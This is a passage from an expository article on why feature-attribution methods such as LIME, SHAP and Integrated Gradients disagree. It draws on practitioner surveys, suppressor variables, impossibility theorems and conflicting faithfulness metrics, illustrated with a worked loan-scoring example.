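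On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole regions of each picture, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods were compared pixel by pixel, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Because the two comparisons used different methods and different feature sizes, they don't show that LIME and KernelSHAP are more reliable. On the news sentences, LIME's average rank correlation with the other five methods was only 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

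Explanation methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. Krishna et al. suggest that complex models are harder to approximate with simple ones, which gives the methods more ways to differ. In further tests on datasets with up to 128 features, disagreement did not change drastically with the number of features, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

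### How data scientists choose

In a second study, 25 people with at least a year's experience in data science compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Thirteen were academics and 12 worked in industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs, and whenever they noticed any disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on.

In 68% of their answers, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This shows that people notice the differences that the measures detect, but it doesn't estimate how common disagreement is, because the team had picked pairs with high disagreement.

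When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method in general, such as a more rigorous theory or a more recent paper. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

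The last reason has some merit, because three of the seven COMPAS features have only two possible values, and Han and colleagues rule out gradient methods for such features. But this doesn't help in choosing between LIME and SHAP. Some participants who gave this reason also meant only that other people use SHAP for tables.

Choosing by intuition is riskier because it favors plausible explanations whether or not they are accurate. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this might indicate bias in the data. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible would have missed this possible sign of bias.

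The team also asked about everyday work, and 14 of the 19 people who answered had encountered disagreements between explanations. Three of the other five said they had not really paid attention to the issue. Of the 14, seven resolved disagreements with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with well-documented software, and five had no clear way to resolve them. These 12 people make up the paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners use ad hoc rules or are unsure what to do. The remaining two used or proposed a measure of faithfulness, but such measures also disagree with each other, so they would still have to choose one.

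Moshkovitz and colleagues found similar habits in a more recent survey, which asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations. The respondents named 40 methods, including 16 for feature attribution. They could give more than one reason for their choice. Eighteen (52.9%) chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 (47.1%) because it was popular, and 10 (29.4%) because rigorous research supported it. Eight said they had not known which method to choose, and nine said they had not known how to set the method's parameters.

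To check the explanations, 15 people compared them with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative measure, and four ran a user study. Eight didn't check for correctness, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge has a similar weakness, since an accurate explanation of a flawed model would fail the comparison.

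Fifteen respondents (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number said that explanations had helped significantly with their goals, and another 11 said they had helped moderately. These answers are compatible, because an engineer can use an explanation to find a mislabelled column and confirm the error in the data without knowing whether the explanation was right about the rest of the model. But the respondents were judging their own projects, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

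The sample was small and self-selected, so people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to reply. Even with a random sample of 34, the true figure behind the 44.1% could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. Most respondents were academics, only six worked in industry, and only three had used explanations to comply with regulations, so the survey is weak evidence about how banks or hospitals choose.

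### Averaging explanations

One response to disagreement is to combine the explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) cites several attempts to build new feature attributions from conflicting ones. These attempts improved measures such as stability and pairwise rank agreement.

In the loan example, averaging the scores from occlusion with those from adding one factor to the reference gives 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, which are exactly the Shapley values. Averaging works here because the model's only joint effect involves two factors. If a joint effect of 6 points needed three factors, the average would give each of them 3 points, while the Shapley value for each would be 2.

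Most averages have no such interpretation. The mean of the occlusion and Shapley values is 3 for each of H, U and D, but switching H or U changes a score by either 4 points or 0, never by 3. Gradients and contributions also have different units, so anyone averaging them must first choose a common scale.

The result also depends on which methods are included. Averaging all seven rows of the earlier loan table gives about 2.51 for H and U, 3 for D and 2.5 for Q, so D ranks first and H and U tie for second. The plain gradient has the same numbers as occlusion, so its row adds no information about the loan. But removing that row lowers H and U to about 2.27 and moves Q into second place. The lender's second reason would therefore depend on whether the average included both identical rows.

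### Training models so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the model instead of the explanations. A neural network normally learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures its prediction errors. They added a penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods:

total loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × disagreement

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much agreement matters. The disagreement term falls as the two explanations' values and ranks become more strongly correlated. The team used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, partly because this kind of training needs differentiable explanations.

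They tested the idea on three datasets with six or seven features each, covering bank marketing, California housing and electricity. On the housing data, with λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training. Accuracy fell as λ increased, but it stayed above that of a linear model on all three datasets. On the electricity data, it fell by less than two percentage points.

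Explanations could agree because they had all become uninformative. To test for this, the team added random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME put a random feature in its top five 11.8% of the time for ordinary models and 9.1% of the time for models trained for agreement. The largest change was for SmoothGrad on the bank data, from 43.1% to less than 1%. These results rule out a gross breakdown in the explanations, but they don't show whether the explanations rank the real features correctly.

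In the loan example, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients rank the four factors differently, so such training would give the model a high penalty. A model that simply adds its factors, such as 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q, would have no penalty because both methods would return the same numbers. But if the joint effect is real, the simpler model is wrong about some applicants.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their networks became more nearly linear as λ increased, but this did not fully explain the improved agreement between explanations. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, also made the networks more linear but hardly improved agreement.

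A lender that can replace its model can reasonably give up a little accuracy for one that is easier to explain. The method does not help someone who must explain a model already in use, because the new explanations describe a different model. The team also did not test whether people make better judgments with models trained this way.

### Agreement as evidence

Scientists often trust a result more when independent methods agree on it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply this idea to explanations. They call an explanation robust only if different methods with the same goal give similar explanations of the same case. In symbols,

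d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

where z is a case and the model's output for it, X(z) and X̂(z) are the two explanations, and φ converts the second into the same form as the first. The distance d between them must be smaller than a tolerance ε, which the user sets for the context. The methods must also give different explanations when the cases are clearly different, since methods that agree about everything may be ignoring the model.

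Schuster and Boge argue that each method must first pass a similar test on its own, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Guided Backpropagation, whose heat maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network, fails the second requirement. Several methods with this flaw could all be wrong even if they agreed perfectly.

Agreement between explanation methods is stronger evidence that they are correct when the methods are more independent. Suppose two methods each name the wrong top feature in 30% of cases. Both are wrong in only 9% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 30% if their errors come from the same source, in which case the second method adds no evidence.

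Explanation methods share many potential sources of error, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. In the loan table, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LIME with p = 0.5 all give 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, but all three use the same reference. If that reference is unsuitable for the lender's question, their agreement doesn't reveal the problem. Likewise, LIME and KernelSHAP both fit linear models, and for the photographs they used the same regions.

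Agreement between two methods is more useful when they calculate the same quantity in different ways. For example, Shapley values for a model made of decision trees can be estimated by sampling or calculated exactly. If both calculations use the same reference and the same rule for removing features, their results should match, and a large gap suggests too few samples or a programming error.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, even when a single method produces them for similar cases. Bove and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can change abruptly from one case to the next, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that. Suppose a model's score stays flat until credit utilization reaches 80% and then rises steeply. Applicants at 79% and 81% would have almost the same score but very different gradients. A rule that similar cases must have similar explanations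 would penalize the gradient method here, even though it describes the model correctly.

Schuster and Boge present their criteria as necessary conditions for trust and accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. They did no new experiments, but the studies they cite show that some popular methods fail the criteria. No one yet knows how much more often explanations that pass are correct. Finding out would require cases where the correct explanation is known.

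### When different explanations are useful

Some researchers question whether disagreement needs a remedy at all. Schuster and Boge, who demand agreement only between methods with the same goal, hold that one event can have several acceptable explanations. For example, one can explain a rainbow by deriving it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, or by tracing sunlight through raindrops. Which explanation is better depends on its purpose.

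In the loan example, two conflicting explanations are both true, and the lender learns more from both than from either alone. Occlusion gives high utilization 4 points, but adding that factor alone gives it 0, so it matters only in combination with something else. Short credit history has the same gap between its two scores, while delinquency and recent inquiries have none. Comparing the explanations therefore identifies the two factors that interact, while averaging the scores would hide the interaction.

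Readers can make sense of differing explanations only if they know what each number measures. A loan officer who sees two unlabelled bar charts can't tell whether they differ because of a joint effect of several features, a different reference point or a software fault. The user studies that Bove and colleagues review found that conflicting explanations confuse people and lower their trust in the system.

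A choice of explanations also makes manipulation easier. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared counterfactual methods using 92,000 explanations, found high levels of disagreement, and concluded that a malicious user with several explanations available can include or exclude whichever features they like. The same is true of feature attribution. A lender that wanted to avoid questions about its utilization records could report correctly calculated Shapley values and name delinquency and recent inquiries as its top two reasons.

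## Fixing the question the explanation must answer

Explanations can disagree simply because they answer different questions, so the first step in choosing a method is to decide what the explanation should be true of. There are at least four questions someone might ask about a refused loan.

| Question | Example | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| What moves this model's output? | Would the score fall if someone entered a lower figure for credit utilization? | Access to the model |
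| What is associated with the outcome in the data? | Do borrowers with high utilization default more often? | Records of past borrowers |
| What would change the outcome in the world? | Would paying down the cards make this borrower less likely to default? | An experiment or causal knowledge |
| What could the affected person change? | Can this applicant pay down the cards, and would the lender then accept? | The model and the applicant's real options |

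The answers can differ widely. In the pneumonia project, asthma lowered the model's risk score and was associated with survival in the hospital records. But intensive care kept the asthmatic patients alive, and no patient could acquire asthma to get a lower score.

Different people also need different answers. Haufe and colleagues describe a developer who wants to remove unused inputs, a physician who wants to know whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring. They argue that no single explanation can serve all three, and they want researchers to define each question formally before designing a method to answer it. Their main evidence is that a feature can be essential to a good model yet have no connection to the outcome.

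### Features that help without predicting anything

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it helps a model suppress noise in another feature. In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, a feature X₂ is independent of the outcome Y, and a second feature mixes the two:

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model is X₁ + X₂, which always equals Y. Suppose that Y is 1 and X₂ is 3. Then X₁ is −2, and the model correctly outputs −2 + 3 = 1. If someone replaces X₂ with 0 and leaves X₁ alone, the output drops to −2. The model's output therefore depends on X₂, even though knowing only X₂ does not help a person predict Y.

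With a reference of 0 for both features, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give −2 to X₁ and 3 to X₂. A reader would naturally take X₂ as the main evidence for the outcome and X₁ as evidence against it. Conditional removal, which fills in a missing feature from similar cases, doesn't solve the problem. If Y is 1 or −1 equally often and X₂ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the Shapley values under conditional removal are about 0.27 for X₁ and 0.73 for X₂.

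Real data are rarely this tidy, so Haufe and colleagues also give a noisy example. Y is again 1 or −1. X₁ is Y plus some noise, and X₂ is only noise, but the two noises are correlated. The best model uses X₂ to estimate the noise in X₁ and subtracts it:

X₁ − (c s₁/s₂) X₂

Here c is the correlation between the noises, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.01, so the irrelevant feature has a slightly larger weight than the relevant one. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive this formula in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* and note that in other settings the irrelevant feature's weight can be more than twice as large as the relevant one's.

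The size of a weight depends partly on the units of measurement. If we rescale both features to have the same spread, the weight of X₂ is only about 0.53 times that of X₁, but still far from zero. Using X₂ is also justified because it raises the model's accuracy from about 87% with X₁ alone to about 97%, even though X₂ alone predicts Y no better than chance.

Blood pressure and age can be related in the same way. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age, but normal blood pressure also rises with age. If the normal reading is 100 plus half the person's age (an invented formula), a reading of 140 is 25 points too high for a 30-year-old but only 5 points too high for a 70-year-old. A good model subtracts the part due to age. Without age as an input, it would tend to mistake healthy old patients for ill ones.

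### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues argue that feature attributions should meet a minimum condition, the statistical association property. A method has this property if

eⱼ ≠ 0 implies that xⱼ and y are statistically dependent

where eⱼ is the importance that the method gives to feature xⱼ, and y is the outcome. In other words, the method never gives importance to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. When the importance is only an estimate, it has to differ from zero by more than chance would explain. The condition is necessary for many purposes but not sufficient. A method that highlighted asthma would satisfy it, since asthma was associated with survival.

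Most popular methods lack the property. Wilming and colleagues found that, in the noisy example, the plain gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give some importance to X₂ whenever the noises are correlated. SHAP does so with either marginal or conditional removal. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, also gives X₂ some importance. Counterfactual explanations also recommend changing X₂.

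A few methods correctly assign X₂ zero importance. One, Pattern, measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the exact example, the output equals Y, which is independent of X₂, so the covariance is zero. These methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

A model that people can read directly has the same problem. Anyone can see that the formula X₁ + X₂ gives both features a weight of 1, but only the data show whether the features are two independent pieces of evidence about the outcome.

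A doctor could reject a sound model for this reason. Suppose the 70-year-old with a reading of 140 is compared with a reference patient, a 50-year-old with a normal reading of 125. The model's score is the number of points above normal for the person's age, which is 5 for the patient and 0 for the reference. The attributions are 15 for blood pressure and −10 for age. The model is right, and removing age would make it worse, but a doctor who knows that the disease is equally common at all ages might take the −10 to mean that old age protects against it and conclude that the model has learned nonsense.

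The doctor could also trust the explanation and draw a false conclusion about the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis might wrongly infer that the disease is more common in one sex. Regulators face a similar difficulty when a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute. The model may be using the attribute to judge applicants or to remove the attribute's influence from another feature, and the attribution alone doesn't show which.

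An engineer who finds a watermark highlighted in a medical scan needs to make the same distinction. If a hospital with sicker patients stamps its scans, the watermark is a confounder. It predicts disease only because of where the scan came from, so a model that relies on it may fail at other hospitals, and removing that reliance would help. But *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can also be a suppressor, if it overlaps the object of interest and the model uses it to subtract the overlap. Removing the model's reliance on the watermark could then do harm.

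The statistical association property is limited because it considers features one at a time. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each 1 or −1 at random, and Y is their product. Neither feature alone helps predict Y, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both features zero importance. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) use a product of two features to argue that testing each feature separately is not enough.

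Looking at features together brings the suppressors back, as another of their examples shows. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the blood glucose reading is

85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. A reading of 125 is what one would expect from a healthy person who ate 100 units of carbohydrate, or from a diabetic who ate none. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values pick up this pattern and count a large breakfast as evidence against the disease, as if it were healthy.

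Martin and Haufe propose a causal version of Shapley values. It calculates what would follow if someone set a patient's glucose reading from outside, rather than comparing patients who have the same reading. Setting the reading breaks its links to both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets no importance. However, the calculation needs a diagram of what causes what, which generally can't be derived from data alone.

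### Explanations of the model alone

Not everyone would say a method fails when it gives importance to X₂. If the method is meant only to describe the model's calculation, 3 is the right importance, because replacing X₂ with 0 in the input lowers the output by exactly 3.

The answer to "What moves the output?" depends on whether the change is to a number typed into a computer or to the patient. If X₂ itself changed in the patient from 3 to 0, X₁ would change from −2 to 1, and the output would still be 1.

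Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal removal suits questions about the model and conditional removal suits questions about the data. In one test, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with the average for all applicants. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking used marginal removal, because conditional removal also gives importance to features that the model never uses but that are correlated with ones it does. In a separate model of mortality, body mass index was one such feature.

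In another test, the team simulated patients' responses to a cancer drug, using 40 of 1,000 genes to determine them. Conditional removal found more of the 40 genes. A biologist looking for genes to study cares little about which of several correlated genes a particular model used.

The results support choosing the removal rule to fit the question. But conditional removal, though "true to the data" in this sense, doesn't guarantee the statistical association property, as the value of 0.73 for X₂ shows. A biologist who used it could still end up studying a suppressor.

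*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) compares explanations to statistics. An explanation summarizes a function the way an average summarizes a dataset, and the summary can be correct without having a useful interpretation. On this view, the suppressor examples show that a reader can't take a number about the model as a number about the disease. They don't reveal an error in SHAP or LIME.

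Haufe and colleagues would answer that people seldom want a description of the model for its own sake. People want to check the model against expert knowledge, make a discovery, or find something to change, and all of these require facts about the data. This seems right for the doctor, who needs to know that age serves as a correction. It doesn't apply to an engineer who is deciding which inputs the software can do without and would be wrong to remove X₂.

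### Changing the decision and changing the outcome

An association with the outcome doesn't show how to change the outcome. A disease may cause a symptom that a model uses for diagnosis, and treating the symptom would improve the model's output without curing the patient. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference. The results have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, which are rarely stated and even less often true. They consider confusing association with causation a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

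For a refused loan applicant, getting accepted is different from becoming more likely to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call these acceptance and improvement, and point out that some actions achieve only the first. In an example from Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, a person opens dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score, which does not improve their finances.

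Avasarala and colleagues describe each action by its effect on the applicant's features, Δx, and its effect on the true outcome, Δy. Opening a dummy account changes x but not y, while paying off a debt might change both. Most methods for advising refused applicants look only for the easiest way to change the prediction, so they may recommend the dummy account. If many applicants follow such advice, the score predicts repayment less accurately. The lender then has to retrain the model, and the advice may stop working.

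In their experiments on credit data, models that accounted for these causal effects gave people less incentive to game the score. The method assumes a linear scoring formula and a known causal diagram. Haufe and colleagues point out that such diagrams are rarely known in practice, so most lenders would have to rely on partial knowledge.

Even for someone who only wants to be accepted, the most important features may be useless. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measure a feature by the share of possible changes to it that would reverse the decision:

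responsiveness = (reachable values that lead to acceptance) / (all reachable values)

In their example, an applicant has three loans and could reduce the number to two, one or none. The model would accept the applicant with two loans or none but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Age has a responsiveness of 0 because the applicant can't change it.

In the four-factor loan example, suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. Without high utilization, the applicant's score would fall from 9.5 to 5.5 and the lender would accept. Without the recent inquiries it would be 7, and without the delinquency it would be 6.5, so neither change would be enough. A longer credit history would also lower the score to 5.5, but that takes years. Paying down the cards is the only quick way to get the loan, yet Shapley values rank delinquency and inquiries highest.

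Cheon and colleagues call such explanations "reasons without recourse". In one example, a model trained on a public credit dataset refused a person. Changing any of the four features that SHAP ranked highest would not have gotten the person approved, but changing monthly income or the number of credit lines could have. A responsiveness of 0 for every feature means either that nothing the person can do will help or that they must change several features at once. The score describes only the model's decision, so people might still be able to game a responsive feature.

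Asking for a counterfactual explanation doesn't fully specify the question either. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists formal requirements for counterfactual methods and proves that no method can meet all of them. Each compatible set of requirements defines a different kind of counterfactual.

### What an attribution can reveal about the model

Questions about the model alone seem easier, because its owner has the model. Yet widely used attributions can fail to answer even simple ones, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference cases:

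φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average of f over the reference cases

A method is linear if, when the model adds up functions of single features, it gives each feature the number it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Occlusion isn't complete, as its total for the loan showed.

A one-feature example shows why completeness causes trouble. Suppose two credit models use only utilization, the applicant is at 80%, and the reference is 0%. In model A, the risk score climbs steadily from 0 at the reference to 2 at 80%, and keeps climbing. In model B, it climbs from 0 to 3 at 60%, then falls to 2 at 80%, and keeps falling. Every complete method assigns utilization a value of 2 in both models, because that is the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's. But if the applicant reduces utilization to 75%,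 the score falls in model A and rises in model B.

The main theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the case, and some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, for any behaviour the user wants to test near the case, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way there and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

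Under these assumptions, the feature can have any attribution, however the model behaves near the case, because adjusting the model further away can produce that attribution without changing the nearby behaviour. Two models with opposite behaviour near the case can therefore have the same attribution, so a reader can't use it to tell them apart.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe this as doing no better than random guessing, in a specific sense. Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether the score rises or falls with a feature. Let specificity be the chance of correctly answering "rises" and sensitivity the chance of correctly answering "falls", each taken for the worst model in the class. The theorem states that

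specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignored the model and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every model in the class. It doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time on the models people use.

The team trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They then tested whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients could be used to predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Both methods were close to chance in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the three image datasets. The image tests concerned single pixels, so they don't show that heat maps fail to find important regions.

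The result is in one way stronger than the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows only that an explanation must fail in some neighbourhood, because here the failure can occur right around the case being explained. But it covers fewer methods, and it does not apply to the plain gradient when changes are small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can then reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

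For larger changes, their solution is to state the question precisely and run the model repeatedly. A lender who wants to know what happens at 75% utilization can enter 75%. To find out whether a feature has any effect within a range, one can try n random values from that range and see whether any of them moves the output by more than a threshold ε. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

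1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change tested and L limits how fast the output can change. Without such a limit, the model could have a narrow spike between the tested values. If L is 1, δ is 5% and ε is 1%, then five runs detect an effect about 92% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features tested together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the paper estimates about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

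The loan example avoids the theorem altogether, because the lender can score all 16 possible applications.

### What the reader has to know already

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, in its November 2026 version, extends this kind of result to more types of explanation. An explanation counts as informative only if, for some random sample of other cases, it rules out at least one set of predictions that was possible given the score alone. Ruling out some of the models that fit the score is not enough, because the remaining models might still be able to produce all the same sets of predictions.

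The table below gives the main results for tabular data. It includes anchors, which explain a decision with a rule such as "income below £20,000 and a recent delinquency". An anchor's precision is the share of cases fitting its rule that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | a smooth function | its slope is limited and can't change abruptly |
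| SHAP with marginal removal | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Any case with the opposite decision | a decision tree of any depth, or a continuous function | the tree's depth is limited |

The proof for SHAP shows how little SHAP values can constrain a complicated model. The values for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the model is a deep enough tree, its outputs for those cases can be changed without affecting its outputs for any finite list of other cases. Many different trees can therefore give the applicant the same SHAP values but give different outputs for everyone else.

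The negative results in the table hold for any finite number of explained cases, provided the anchors don't overlap. Even if a bank published SHAP values for thousands of customers, an outsider would have no guarantee about the next customer without also knowing something about the model's complexity.

Some explanations contain more information. An anchor with 100% precision is informative for trees of any depth, because it settles the decision for every case that fits the rule. The closest possible counterfactual is also informative, because every case nearer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. In practice, counterfactual software searches for a nearby case and can't guarantee that it has found the closest one.

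Under the strict standard used in these results, an explanation rules out a model only if the two are logically incompatible. An engineer who thinks that wildly irregular models are unlikely could still learn something from SHAP, but the paper leaves probabilistic arguments to future work. It accepts that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging. The standard is more reasonable for a customer who wants to contest a decision and has no reason to assume that the bank's model is simple.

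Being informative is also a weak requirement. An explanation can meet it by determining how the model behaves in even a tiny region around the case, which may not help the applicant. The paper recommends supplementing the explanation with other information, such as how complex the model is or how stable its predictions are. For a tree-based credit model, the lender could state the maximum tree depth.

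### One model or all equally good models

A lender also has to decide whether the question is about the model in use or every model that fits the data equally well. Suppose that short credit history and high utilization almost always occur together. One training run might put all the weight on credit history and the next might put it all on utilization, yet the two models would make almost the same predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such situations no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the feature scores add up to a total.

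The core of the proof is that a faithful ranking has to put credit history first for one model and utilization first for the other, so it changes when the lender retrains. A stable ranking stays the same, so it is wrong about one of the models. Declaring a tie avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete. The theorem requires only that equally good models exist that use the features differently, and a proof checker has verified it.

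The paper's remedy is to average the attributions over many retrained models. With M models, the random variation in the average shrinks roughly as 1/M, and features that can replace each other end up tied. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features carry information about default. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because only one model made the decision and the average may give importance to a feature that model ignored.

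## Testing accuracy when the right explanation is unknown

Once a lender has decided what its explanation should describe, it can test whether the description is accurate. There is no correct explanation to compare it with, so most tests check something that should be true if the description is accurate. For example, if an explanation names high utilization as a main reason for a refusal, changing the utilization entry should change the model's score. An evaluation criterion, or metric, turns this kind of check into a number.

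Researchers have proposed many criteria for faithfulness, and two criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, as the loan example shows. The lender can score all 16 possible applications exactly, so none of the conflicts below comes from sampling error.

### Removing the named features or keeping only them

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare eight criteria. Two of the best known apply to explanations that name a set of features R:

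comprehensiveness = s(all features) − s(all except R)

sufficiency = s(all features) − s(only R)

Here s is the model's score, and any feature left out takes the reference's value. In the original versions, which were for text, the tester deletes words and s is the probability of the predicted class. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the features the model really relies on should lower the score. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because it measures how far the score falls when the model has only the named features.

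| Factors named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| H and U | 4 | 5.5 |
| H and D, or U and D | 7 | 6.5 |
| H and Q, or U and Q | 6.5 | 7 |
| D and Q | 5.5 | 4 |

By comprehensiveness, the best explanation of the refusal is short credit history and delinquency (H and D), tied with high utilization and delinquency (U and D). Removing H eliminates the 4-point joint effect of H and U, so removing U as well would take away no more points. By sufficiency, the best explanation is delinquency and recent inquiries (D and Q), which produce 5.5 of the 9.5 points by themselves. A lender that looked for the features whose individual correction removes the most points would name H and U, at 4 points each, but that pair has the worst comprehensiveness.

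Every method in the earlier loan table selected either H and U or D and Q. The pairs with the best comprehensiveness each contain only one of H and U. No method selected one of these pairs, because H and U play identical roles in the model and each method gave them equal numbers.

Two related criteria add random noise to features instead of removing them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average size of the change in the model's output when noise is added to the top-ranked features, and it should be large. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same measure for the remaining features, and it should be small.

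### Testing the numbers

Other criteria test the size of each feature's importance as well as the choice of features. Infidelity compares the change that an explanation predicts with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here φᵢ is the importance of feature i, and I is the change that the tester subtracts from the case x. For the loan, Iᵢ is 1 if the tester replaces factor i with the reference's value and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the predicted fall in the score, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better.

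The formula doesn't determine which changes to test, and the choice decides the winner:

| Test inputs | Infidelity of occlusion (4, 4, 3, 2.5) | Infidelity of Shapley values (2, 2, 3, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one factor, chosen at random | 0 | 2 |
| Replace each factor with probability 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| Replace all four factors | 16 | 0 |

Occlusion is exact for single replacements because it computes its values from them, but its total is 4 points too high when all the factors change at once, a squared error of 16. Shapley values have the right total but are 2 points too low for a single change to H or U. If the tester replaces each factor independently with probability q, infidelity is 16q² for occlusion and 8q(1 − q) for Shapley values. Occlusion therefore has lower infidelity than Shapley values when q is below 1/3 and higher infidelity when q is above 1/3.

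Faithfulness correlation is more lenient. The tester picks many random sets S of n features, replaces each set, and calculates

correlation between s(x) − s(x without S) and Σ φᵢ for i in S

This checks only whether the sets with larger total importance cause larger falls in the score. Doubling every number in an explanation would leave the result unchanged. But the ranking still depends on n:

| Factors replaced at once | Occlusion | Shapley values |
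|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −0.34 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.92 | 0.95 |

A tester would conclude that Shapley values are worse than useless if they used sets of one, and that occlusion is worse than useless if they used sets of three.

### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, researchers often test only the order of importance. A deletion curve shows the score as the tester removes features one at a time, starting with the most important. If the order is right, the score should fall quickly, making the area under the curve small. An insertion curve starts from the reference, often a blurred copy of the image, and shows the score as the tester restores features in the same order. The score should then rise quickly, making the area large.

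The table gives the area under the curve for three orderings of the loan factors. Each area is divided by the number of steps, so it equals the curve's average height.

| Order of importance | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| H, U, D, Q (occlusion) | 4.56 | 3.94 |
| D, Q, H, U (Shapley values) | 3.81 | 4.69 |
| H, D, Q, U | 3.19 | 3.31 |

Shapley values beat occlusion on both curves. The third order has the best possible deletion score but does worse than both methods on insertion. It puts short credit history (H) first and high utilization (U) last, although the two factors have the same role in the formula. Removing U after H changes nothing, so an order can score well on deletion while treating U as irrelevant. On the insertion curve, putting H first wastes a step because H adds nothing until U is present.

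### How widely the criteria conflict

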